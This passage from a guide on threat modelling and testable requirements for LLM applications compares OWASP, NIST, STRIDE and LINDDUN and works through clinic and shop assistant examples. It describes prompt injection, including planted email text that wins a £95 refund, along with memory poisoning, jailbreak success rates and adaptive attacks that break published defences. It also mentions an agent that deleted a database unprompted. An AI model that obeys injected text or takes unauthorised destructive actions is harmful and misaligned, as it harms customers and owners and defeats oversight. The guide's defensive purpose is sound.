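STRIDE and LINDDUN contradict each other because STRIDE treats being able to deny an action as a threat, while LINDDUN treats being unable to deny it as one. Both concerns apply to the clinic, which wants proof of who cancelled an appointment but has little reason to keep proof of what a patient asked. It could keep named records of appointment changes for a year and delete the text of patients' questions after a few weeks. A developer who used only STRIDE might log everything, including patients' questions, and consider that an improvement.

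### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP wrote its Top 10 for LLM Applications specifically for software built around language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the categories of the 2026 edition, which came out in August:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, or giving a model more power than its task needs
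4. Supply chain risks, which come from models, data and code that other people supply
5. Data and model poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data or the model
6. Unbounded consumption, such as running up the bill with endless requests
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the numerical indexes that many applications use to search documents
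10. Improper output handling, or passing a model's output to other software without checking it

OWASP defines security broadly enough to include misinformation and excessive agency, neither of which needs an attacker. The Replit deletion fits naturally under excessive agency. However, OWASP does not treat privacy as a separate subject. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* puts health records, confidential business data, passwords and the training methods of proprietary models into one category. A leaked diagnosis would therefore get the same label as a leaked price list, although only the leaked diagnosis harms a patient.

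The order is also partly a matter of judgement, so the clinic shouldn't read much into the difference between third place and sixth. OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents for this edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection still came first, despite relatively few recorded incidents. The low count might mean that successful attacks are rare or that victims mistook them for accidents. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the experts' vote, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

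OWASP published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025, according to NeuralTrust. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) between them name eight of its categories: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. NeuralTrust adds cascading failures and rogue agents. The list matters to the clinic as soon as its assistant can change the calendar. For instance, the developers would ask whether a letter can poison the assistant's memory by planting a false note that it loads next month.

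MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a collection of the steps that attackers take against AI systems. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS also records cases, including one in which people submitted slightly altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused that family to be misclassified. Testers can get useful ideas from the steps in these cases. But a list of attackers' steps offers little help with an agent that deletes a database without any attacker being involved.

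### What NIST files under "privacy"

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines privacy more broadly than most patients would expect. It defines a privacy compromise as a leak of restricted or proprietary information, which includes details of a model's weights or architecture as well as its training data. It therefore classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a close imitation. The victim is usually a company, and the attack may reveal nothing about any person.

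They know that the usage is odd. They explain that traditional security specialists would call this confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both kinds of leak. In a footnote, they add that a "privacy violation" here means a loss of confidential information about a model, which may or may not harm individuals. Prompt extraction is in the same group, although the clinic's system prompt contains nothing about its patients.

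Liao and colleagues, by contrast, excluded papers on model stealing when they collected research on privacy threats, because they considered it a security problem. So if a supplier says it has tested for "privacy attacks", the clinic has to ask whose list the supplier used.

How a threat list defines privacy also affects the choice of defence. Vassilev and colleagues recommend differential privacy against attacks that reconstruct training data or detect who was in it. But they warn that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. A supplier could therefore use differential privacy correctly and still be open to model extraction, which NIST classes as a privacy attack.

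For generative AI, NIST lists a fourth attacker goal alongside breaking availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues call it misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a system. As models became more capable, developers added restrictions to prevent harmful uses, which gave attackers something new to break. The older three goals don't cover this well, because a user who gets instructions for making a poison may have exposed no secret, altered no record and left the service running normally.

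Vassilev and colleagues don't list the harms that count as misuse because these vary by developer. They can still classify the attacks because the same techniques tend to work across models and kinds of harm. The clinic's incident record already allows "misuse" as a cause.

NIST sorts attacks by goal, so one technique can appear several times. Its index for generative AI lists prompt injection under all four goals, while OWASP has a single entry for it. Counting the "threats" a team found with each list would therefore be a poor way to judge which list is better.

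The index in Vassilev and colleagues' publication is also a poor place to look for model extraction, because it lists the attack only under predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts. The generative version is in the main text, under information extraction. NIST reported in June 2025 that the first page of the index contains an error, which is another reason to consult the text.

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and ordinary cyberattacks on the platforms that run AI. These two exclusions matter more than anything above. The wrong dose and DeepSeek's open database of chat logs would both be outside their scope. They state these limits clearly, and the limits are sensible for a work on attacks against machine learning. But a clinic that used only this list would have no entry for either problem.

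### Three methods applied to one company's system

A comparison by Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, gives some evidence of how much the choice of categories affects the threats that a team finds. They searched the Scopus database in June 2025 for threat modelling methods suited to generative AI and got 337 papers. Reading titles and abstracts left 137, and reading the full texts left eight. From these they chose three methods:

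- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on three things: datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific assets such as prompts to the data flow diagram. It is the only one of the three with its own software, which draws on ATLAS and another OWASP resource, the AI Exchange.

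They tried all three methods on a real system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then produces market reports for them. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analyzed only four processes that used generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then matched the threats from each method to the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 edition.

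| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
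| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The most serious gap is prompt injection, in the top row. This system reads emails and PDFs from outside the company, so prompt injection is one of the first threats a specialist would check for. The AI-as-a-Service framework had no category for it, and the analysis based on that framework did not report it.

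That result depends partly on how the researchers matched the terms. The framework included "evasion", which they describe as manipulating outside input to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. Hidden instructions in a PDF seem to fit that description. The researchers counted data poisoning as covered, although the framework did not name it either, because an analyst could treat poisoning as tampering. Someone else could reasonably have filled in the top row too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge that their own interpretation may have influenced the matching, and say they left out doubtful cases.

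Still, a developer who has never heard of prompt injection might read "evasion" and think of spam that slips past a filter. A category is much more useful if it makes readers think of the threats it covers.

ADMIn uses "data exfiltration" to mean membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a record was in a model's training data. Most security engineers would take the phrase to mean copying data out, as in EchoLeak. If the clinic's developers read in a report that they should prevent data exfiltration from the assistant, they would probably inspect its outgoing messages and not check what the model had learned in training.

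None of the methods covered supply chain risks, even though this company relied on models from an outside provider. They also omitted excessive agency, which OWASP has since moved from sixth place to third. Omitting system prompt leakage is less worrying, because there is disagreement over whether it matters in itself. However, OWASP has replaced that category with hidden context exposure, which covers any hidden operating information, so the gap is now wider.

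The comparison gave a method no credit for finding a threat outside OWASP's ten categories. For example, the table had no row for customers not knowing what the company stored about them.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven measures, including how well it identified AI-specific threats and how little effort it would take to use. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as software. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that, on its own, the team would not have spotted data leaking through cloud services. Others asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to the team's ticketing system.

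These ratings are weak evidence about which method works best, because the participants had read a report on the three methods but hadn't used any of them. The report also included the comparison with OWASP's list, so they knew which method had the widest coverage before scoring them. Their comments on templates and tickets are probably more reliable, since they know their own working habits.

### Extending LINDDUN to generative AI

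Liao and colleagues reviewed research and analysed an application to find which privacy threats LINDDUN missed in generative AI. They report reviewing 58 papers in their introduction but 65 in their description of the method.

Their search shows how a literature review can miss relevant papers that use different terms. In the first round they looked for papers whose abstracts contained "privacy" and a term such as "language model". They concede that this could have missed recent attacks described with words like "data exfiltration" or "AI agents", so they added a second round based on surveys and a third by hand. About 45% of the papers in the final set concerned what a user can extract from a system's output, while only 13% concerned an agent that exposes data to other systems. Mireshghallah and Li found a similar imbalance.

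The application was a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. Three threat modelling researchers analysed it with the original LINDDUN and found 127 threats, which two people from industry then reviewed. One threat that would worry Dana is that the chatbot could tell an employee that her leave was approved and later deny having said so.

Most of what they found fitted the existing categories. They changed three of the seven threat types, adding nine more specific threats, which LINDDUN calls characteristics:

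- Under data disclosure, they added fabrication, in which a model invents personal data that people then treat as true. They also added leaks through intermediate data, such as the numerical representations of text inside a system, which an attacker can sometimes turn back into the original.
- Under unawareness and unintervenability, they added five characteristics. Four concern people's difficulty in seeing, correcting or erasing data that a model has absorbed or invented. The fifth is interference with personal decisions, which includes manipulation by a chatbot.
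- Under non-compliance, they added breaches of the EU's AI Act and of AI standards.

They also added 100 examples to LINDDUN's knowledge base. The examples may be the most valuable part for a clinic, because "unintervenability" is hard to understand without a concrete case, such as a patient who can't get a false note removed.

Liao and colleagues tested the extended version on a multi-agent assistant that could book travel, order food and write messages. They found 98 threats, nine of which relied on the new characteristics, and did not need to add further characteristics. They take the low share as support for building on an existing framework. That seems right, but the share doesn't measure how much the extension helps. No second team analysed the same assistant with the original LINDDUN, so nobody knows how many of the nine threats it would have found under a broader heading, or how many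 of the other 89 it would have missed without the new examples.

Whether LINDDUN had a gap depends on what counts as covering an attack. Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) say in *PriMod4AI* that the original LINDDUN does not cover membership inference or model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive information from a model's output, so they built a second knowledge base for such attacks. Liao and colleagues put membership inference under "detecting", where it fits the definition almost perfectly. Savaliya and colleagues also assign each attack in their second knowledge base to the nearest LINDDUN category, so the two groups disagree less about classification than they seem to. The original had a place for membership inference but did not name it, much as the AI-as-a-Service framework had "evasion".

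These studies make it plausible that named categories and concrete examples help people find threats, but none of them isolates the effect of clearer definitions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared whole methods that also differed in their diagrams, catalogues and software, and Liao and colleagues changed the categories and the examples together. A direct test would give two groups of teams the same diagram and headings, give only one group precise definitions, and compare the threats each group found.

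### From a threat to a fix

Developers who have found a threat still need to know what to do about it. In September 2026, several of the people behind the LINDDUN extension took up this problem in *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026). They argue that privacy engineers know plenty about threats and remedies but have no detailed guide to choosing remedies for particular threats in generative AI. OWASP's list organises its remedies by vulnerability and ATLAS by attack technique, so neither fills the gap. This is a position paper with no experiment, but its main example is persuasive.

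Suppose the clinic's assistant falsely tells a doctor that Ines has missed three appointments. Ines asks the clinic to correct its records, but the booking system is already correct. The model generated the false claim when it wrote the reply. The clinic can delete any copy in a log or a saved memory, but the model may generate the claim again. A correction request form, the usual remedy for inaccurate personal data, does almost nothing here. The clinic would do better to let the assistant mention attendance only when it has just looked it up in the booking system.

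The category "data disclosure" would be a poor guide to that fix. Most remedies in that category reduce the data a system collects or shares, but this data did not exist until the model produced it. Bellemans and colleagues therefore want guidance that starts from the specific cause of a threat.

A published list may include remedies that the application's owner can't apply. For example, a clinic that rents a model can't train it with differential privacy, because only the provider controls the training. The clinic can save time by noting beside each threat whether the clinic controls the training data, the model's weights or only the prompts and surrounding software. If it controls only the prompts and software, it needs to ask the provider for any fix that requires retraining.

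### Choosing and combining lists

The developers can test a list before they adopt it by checking whether it covers failures they already know about. The table does this for seven failures. Some of the answers are matters of judgement, particularly for STRIDE and LINDDUN, whose categories are broad.

| Failure | STRIDE | OWASP LLM list (2026) | NIST AI 100-2 | LINDDUN with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
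| Planted text makes the assistant email a record to a stranger | Information disclosure | Prompt injection | Privacy compromise | Data disclosure |
| The assistant gives the wrong dose, with no attacker | No clear place | Misinformation | Out of scope | Fabrication |
| An agent deletes the database unprompted | Tampering, denial of service | Excessive agency | Out of scope | Non-compliance, at a stretch |
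| A manager learns Dana's diagnosis | No clear place, since her account had permission | Sensitive information disclosure | Out of scope | Data disclosure |
| A patient doesn't know that the assistant keeps notes on her | No clear place | No clear place | Out of scope | Unawareness |
| The provider leaves its log database open | Information disclosure | Poor fit, since the data doesn't leave through the model | Out of scope | Data disclosure |
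| Someone copies the model by querying it | Information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure, at a stretch | Privacy compromise | Left out as a security matter |

No single list covers all seven well, but STRIDE, OWASP's list and LINDDUN together do. The clinic could reasonably use those three, and add OWASP's list for agents once the assistant can act on its own. NIST's taxonomy is more useful to an organisation that trains or fine-tunes models, but the clinic can use it for questions to ask its supplier, and ATLAS for ideas when it plans tests.

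Applying every list to every part of the system would take too long. If the diagram has 20 elements, STRIDE's six categories, OWASP's ten and LINDDUN's seven produce 460 combinations, which would take 23 hours at three minutes each. The developers could instead apply STRIDE everywhere, OWASP's list only to the five elements that handle the model's input or output, and LINDDUN only to the twelve that carry information about people. This leaves 254 combinations and takes a little under 13 hours. If an element's role changes, for example when the billing system starts sending text to the model, they should check it against the lists they skipped.

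The same failure will often appear under several headings. The clinic should write it down once, in its own words, along with the promise it would break, and then add the published labels. The 2026 OWASP edition helps with this labelling because it maps its categories to NIST, ATLAS, OWASP's own list for agents, and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. But a mapping can't reveal a threat that all the lists omit. It can also make two categories look more alike than they are, so the developers should read both definitions before treating a match as exact.

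An empty space in the finished threat model is ambiguous. Perhaps the developers looked and found nothing, perhaps the system has no such component, or perhaps nobody looked. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used different marks for the first two, and the clinic can do the same in a short note for each list:

> On 5 December, we applied the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM list to the five elements that handle model input or output. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses does not apply, because our search tool matches ordinary keywords. We have not examined the supply chain entry and are waiting for the provider's answers. The list does not cover whether patients know about the notes that the assistant keeps, so we used LINDDUN for that.

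The edition matters because OWASP reuses its numbers. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 list and is misinformation in the 2026 list. If the clinic records only "LLM07: checked", the next developer won't know whether anyone has looked for wrong doses.

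## Writing definitions as requirements that can be tested

Once developers know which threats matter to them, they can turn each one into a requirement, a promise precise enough that a test could show it was broken. The clinic's rule about patient A and patient B is an example. A full set of requirements has to cover mistakes as well as attacks, and specify how many failures the owner will accept, because no model behaves perfectly.

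This section uses an invented example, Larkfield, an online shop that sells household goods, including bathroom aids for older and disabled people. Its AI support assistant reads 500 customer emails a day, retrieves account records, writes replies and is allowed to refund up to £100. Real products do similar work. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes additions to Amazon's customer service software. Larkfield's director has given its two developers a single requirement: "It must be secure and private."

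### The parts of a requirement

A usable requirement has eight parts. The table fills them in for Larkfield's account records.

| Part | Question | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protecting? | A customer's account record |
| Affected person | Who suffers if this fails? | The customer whom the record describes |
| Property | What must stay true? | Confidentiality: no other customer learns any of it |
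| Attacker or ordinary cause | What must the promise withstand? | Anyone who can email the shop, and software faults |
| Point of enforcement | Which component refuses? | The account service, which opens only the record that matches the sender's verified address |
| Tolerated failure rate | How often may it fail? | Never |
| Evidence | What would convince a sceptic? | A code review, and tests with invented customers |
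| Owner | Who has to act when it fails? | The developer who runs the account service |

The entry for the attacker should also limit what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Larkfield assumes that nobody else controls the customer's mailbox. The shop should state in the requirement that the account service will open the record for anyone else who does.

Each requirement should cover one property, because a system can pass one half of a combined requirement and fail the other, leaving the tester without a clear result. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five language models drafted requirements for a security training platform. Some drafts combined confidentiality with integrity, and the researchers had to split them.

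The point of enforcement is the part developers are most likely to leave until later. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions a project that included security concerns in its requirements but postponed the organisation's own safeguards until after the prototype. A blank in the table makes such a gap easy to see.

### Guaranteed by design, or only measured

Developers can credibly promise that a failure will never happen only if something other than the model enforces the promise. To check, they can use Rescorla's assumption that the model is malicious. If the account service would still open only the sender's record, the design guarantees that part of the promise. If the result depends on what the model writes, the developers can only measure how often the promise is broken.

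*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* separates authorisation requirements, which state who may do what, from safety requirements, which rule out unacceptable outcomes. Authorisation is usually easier to guarantee, because ordinary code can check an identity or an amount against a rule but can't reliably recognise bad advice. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly divides the controls on agents that spend money. It puts hard limits, such as spending caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible, and uses thresholds, signed logs and referral to a person for judgements about meaning.

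In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how much difference this makes by replaying 4,371 attacks on 14 models. The attacks came from a contest in which people competed for prize money to trick a payment agent at a simulated bank. In the three set-ups that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs. When ordinary code checked each transfer before it happened, there were no forbidden transfers in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. Uchibeke's company makes the check, but anyone would expect roughly this result from code that compares a recipient with a list.

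The check established where the money went, but not whether the person asking deserved it. Larkfield has the same problem. Its payment service can ensure that a refund is under £100 and goes back to the card used for the purchase, but it can't verify whether the kettle arrived broken.

Larkfield can only measure how well human approval works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. When participants wrote their own permission rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the request, and a person had approved 133 of them. If Larkfield's staff approve each refund, the company should still count how many bad ones they let through.

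### Eight requirements for the support assistant

The developers replace the director's sentence with eight promises.

| Name | Promise | Affected person | Attacker or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | No part of a customer's record reaches anyone except that customer, support staff and the model's provider | The customer | Anyone who can email the shop; software faults |
| Refund limits | Refunds never exceed £100 per order or £1,500 a day in total, and go only to the card that paid | Larkfield | Any output from the model |
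| Refund errors | The assistant grants and refuses refunds as the returns policy says | Customers and Larkfield | Honest mistakes |
| Refund manipulation | Nothing written in an email wins a refund that the policy forbids | Larkfield | Someone who knows the system prompt and keeps trying |
| Retention | 30 days after a case closes, Larkfield's systems hold no copy of the email or of notes made from it | The customer and anyone the email mentions | Forgotten copies; failed deletions |
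| Health details | No reply or saved note mentions a health condition that the customer did not raise in that email | The customer, or the person they shop for | Guesses that the model makes from past orders |
| Cost | No single sender can stop the assistant from answering other people | Other customers | Floods of long emails |
| Dangerous advice | No reply contradicts a product's safety instructions | Whoever uses the product | False statements by the model |

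They then decide how to enforce and check each one.

| Name | Enforced by | Failures allowed | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Account service and mail service | None | Code review; planted records | Back-end developer |
| Refund limits | Payment service | None | Automatic tests at every release | Back-end developer |
| Refund errors | The model | 2 in 100 decisions | Monthly check of 300 decisions | Support manager |
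| Refund manipulation | The model, with the refund limits capping the loss | No success in a five-day test | Testers who adapt their attacks | Assistant's developer |
| Retention | A daily deletion program | None | A planted case | Data protection lead |
| Health details | A filter on past orders, then the model | 1 in 1,000 replies to customers who have bought health products | 3,000 test emails; human review | Data protection lead |
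| Cost | A limit on each sender | None | A simulated flood | Back-end developer |
| Dangerous advice | The model; staff answer questions about bathroom aids | 1 in 1,000 replies about products | 3,000 test questions | Product safety manager |

The wording "may refund up to £100" leaves out what the limit applies to. If it applies to each refund, a customer could recover the price of a £1,000 sofa in ten emails. If all 500 daily emails obtained £100 refunds, the shop would lose £50,000 in a day, so the developers capped the daily total.

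A daily spending limit would protect the shop's money, but one person with a script could use up the whole budget early in the day, and then nobody would get an answer. Larkfield limits each sender and gives all unknown addresses a shared quarter of the budget, so that someone who invents a thousand addresses can't use up the known customers' share. Emails over the limit go to staff.

The retention promise covers only Larkfield's own systems, because the developers can't delete data held by the model's provider. A contract with the provider has to cover the copy held there. The shop also has to keep a record of each payment for its accounts, so the promise covers the email and the notes but not the record of the refund.

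The developers first treated the requirement on health details as something to measure, then enforced part of it through the design. The account service now leaves past orders out of the prompt unless the email is about them. When the orders are left out, the model can't use the purchase of a shower seat to guess at a customer's health.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the developers send 300 test emails and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* trials with no failures, this bound is approximately 3/*n*.

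For Larkfield, a 1% failure rate would mean five failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were slightly wrong refunds, but it would be a disaster if they were leaks of customers' records. To show by testing alone that the assistant leaks less than one record a year, the developers would need about 550,000 clean trials, three times the 182,500 emails that arrive in a year. This is the practical reason for guaranteeing a limit on leaks by design.

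If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, they need to run a new set of trials on the repaired assistant, because the 299 that passed tested the old version.

A requirement about attacks has to state how many tries the attacker gets, because the number of tries matters as much as the success rate. An attack that works one time in ten falls well short of the 50% reliability that OpenAI asks for in some bounty reports, but it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

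Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods different numbers of tries. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to work, while the other got a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

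These calculations assume independent trials, and rewording ten emails thirty times each doesn't give 300 independent trials. Uchibeke's clean result came from 69,297 runs, which would put the upper bound at 0.0043% if every run were independent. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, and people tend to repeat themselves within a session. Uchibeke therefore quotes 3/790, or 0.38%, almost 90 times higher. The forbidden transfers by unprotected models were also clustered, with 67 of the 140 coming from one session.

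Cases also differ in difficulty. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attacks across five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would practically never all fail, so some cases must have resisted almost every time. The tested model dates from 2024, but NIST's advice to report results for each task separately still holds. An overall average counts a hijacked assistant that sends a harmless email the same as one that sends out a customer's files.

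Results from small tests need particular caution. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial payment tasks. That is a very good result, but on its own it can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 11% on similar tasks. The evidence also has to name the exact model. When a seller in the benchmark asked nine times for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. Larkfield therefore has to repeat its tests if it switches to a cheaper model from the same company.

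In that benchmark, 112 of the 141 recorded scams were repeat charges or charges above the listed price. A buyer can catch both by checking receipts and price lists. Larkfield's payment service can likewise block a second refund for the same item, whatever the model generates.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the environment in which the model runs. VentureBeat compared two results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Neither result is strong evidence about an assistant that reads email, so Larkfield has to run its own tests.

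### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound also assumes that the 300 test emails are representative of future emails. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. With enough varied examples, Larkfield can estimate how the assistant will handle emails from ordinary customers, because they don't write emails to exploit its weaknesses.

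An attacker who sees an email fail can change it, send another, and keep only what works. The emails that reach Larkfield next month will depend on the defence it has this month, so no fixed sample can represent them. A clean result on a fixed test set shows that the assistant resists those attacks, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found a large gap between the two:

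- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.
- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that did best on fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, although it ran the adaptive tests on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.
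- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time within 15 tries. An adaptive attacker with 200 tries per scenario got through at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios.
- NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 models.

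Anthropic's result needs some qualification. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which an outsider could rarely do, and every successful attack was against an older model that answers when a safety filter diverts a request. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in tests with a weaker attacker and 2,826 in tests with a stronger one, and none succeeded. But customers get the whole system, including the older model, so the higher figure is the relevant one for them.

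Larkfield can still write a testable promise about such attackers if it states their resources instead of a probability. For refund manipulation, two testers who know the system prompt get five days and up to 2,000 emails, and the assistant fails if either obtains a forbidden refund. A pass shows only that two people with those resources didn't manage it. Someone else still might, so the payment service also caps the loss. The developers should keep any email that works and resend it after every update, since fixed tests are good for showing whether an old fault has come back.

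### Evidence for privacy claims

The simplest privacy test uses planted records, like the clinic's invented diagnosis. Larkfield creates an invented customer, Orla Finch, who lives at 14 Quince Row and once ordered a heron-blue colander. Testers then write from other addresses and try to learn anything about her. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also used planted secrets, with an automated attacker that learned from each attempt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked outgoing text allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

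That is strong evidence for checking output in code, at least for secrets with a known form. A filter can still miss a reworded detail, so testers should read a sample of replies as well as searching them. They should also search logs, saved notes and outgoing web requests.

Larkfield rents its model and trains nothing, so it can skip membership inference tests for now. Suppose it later fine-tunes a model on 1,000 old emails. A tester mixes these with 1,000 similar emails the model never saw, then runs an attack that tries to pick out the training emails. The attack flags 20 of the training emails and one of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 51%, barely better than chance, and a supplier could report this as a pass. Yet 20 of the 21 flagged emails were in the training data, so the attack exposes a few customers with near certainty.

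The requirement should therefore set a low false positive rate and limit how many members the attack may find at that rate. Here the attack finds 2% of the training emails at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate is based on only one false alarm in 1,000 outside emails, so the true rate could be almost 0.5%. Using 10,000 outside emails would give a more reliable estimate. If the developers trained with differential privacy, they would also have a limit guaranteed by the training method, for whatever unit it protects.

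A deletion check takes four steps:

1. Orla sends an email with an unusual phrase in it, and a member of staff closes the case.
2. Before the deadline, the data protection lead searches the database, logs, saved notes, search index and cache for the phrase, and makes sure that the search finds the copies that should be there. Without this step, a broken search would look like a perfect deletion.
3. On day 31, the lead repeats the search.
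4. Orla writes again and asks about her earlier email, in case the assistant has a copy that nobody listed.

Backups need a separate rule because many systems can't remove a single email from a backup. Larkfield could delete each backup within the same 30 days, or change its promise to set a later deletion date for backups. Whenever it restores a backup, it should also repeat any deletions made since that backup was created.

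If a model was trained on the email, searching the stores proves little about the model. Nasr and colleagues write that stronger tests have regularly broken techniques including methods for making models forget and defences against membership inference.

None of these checks shows whether a disclosure fits its context. Deciding that usually takes human judgement. Reviewers can work with pairs of emails. For example, in one email a customer says she bought a shower seat after a hip operation and asks how much weight it holds. The reply may mention the operation. In the other, a customer with the same order history asks when her kettle will arrive, and the reply should mention neither the seat nor her hip. For each reply, the reviewers note the five parameters of contextual integrity.

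They should also count the times the assistant withholds too much. An assistant that never mentions past orders would pass every test that checks for disclosed health details, but it would be useless to someone returning a shower seat. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* requires a calendar agent both to withhold unrelated private information and to tell the attendees when an event changes.

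### Three incidents

In the assistant's first month, three things go wrong.

A customer's email includes a paragraph that looks like a note from the returns department, and the assistant refunds £95 for a kettle the customer never returned. The refund was within the limits, since it was under £100 and went to the right card. But it broke the promise about refund manipulation, so the assistant's developer is responsible for the incident. It doesn't count towards the 2 in 100 allowed for honest mistakes, because that allowance covers only mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. The developer searches other emails for the same paragraph, then changes the payment service to check the warehouse's list of returned goods before paying.

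Another customer asks about a late delivery, and the assistant replies, "I hope you're recovering well." Her account shows a shower seat and a raised toilet seat, which she bought for her father. The reply breaks the health details promise, even though the assistant guessed wrong about her health, but it doesn't break the records promise, because no record reached the wrong person. One such reply may fall within the permitted 1 in 1,000, but the data protection lead still investigates, because the filter should have kept those orders out of the prompt.

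In the third incident, a customer asks "Where is my order?" and receives a stranger's name and address. The developers had saved answers to common questions to reduce costs, and the software reused one without checking whose it was. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this cross-context disclosure and list faulty cache keys among its causes. The records promise allows no failures, so the back-end developer turns the assistant off until the cache is fixed. The account service had worked correctly, but the saved answers never passed through it, and a guarantee by design covers only the routes that go through the point of enforcement. Two testers asking the same question from different accounts would have found the fault.

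Zhang and colleagues argue that builders should expect such failures and monitor for them after release, because testing can't remove them all. Larkfield receives 3,500 emails in its first week, more than in any of its tests. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. If the payment service rejects 14 refunds to one address in an afternoon, somebody should investigate before the next attempt. The logs used for this monitoring contain customers' emails, so the retention promise also applies to the logs.

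### Signs of a badly written requirement

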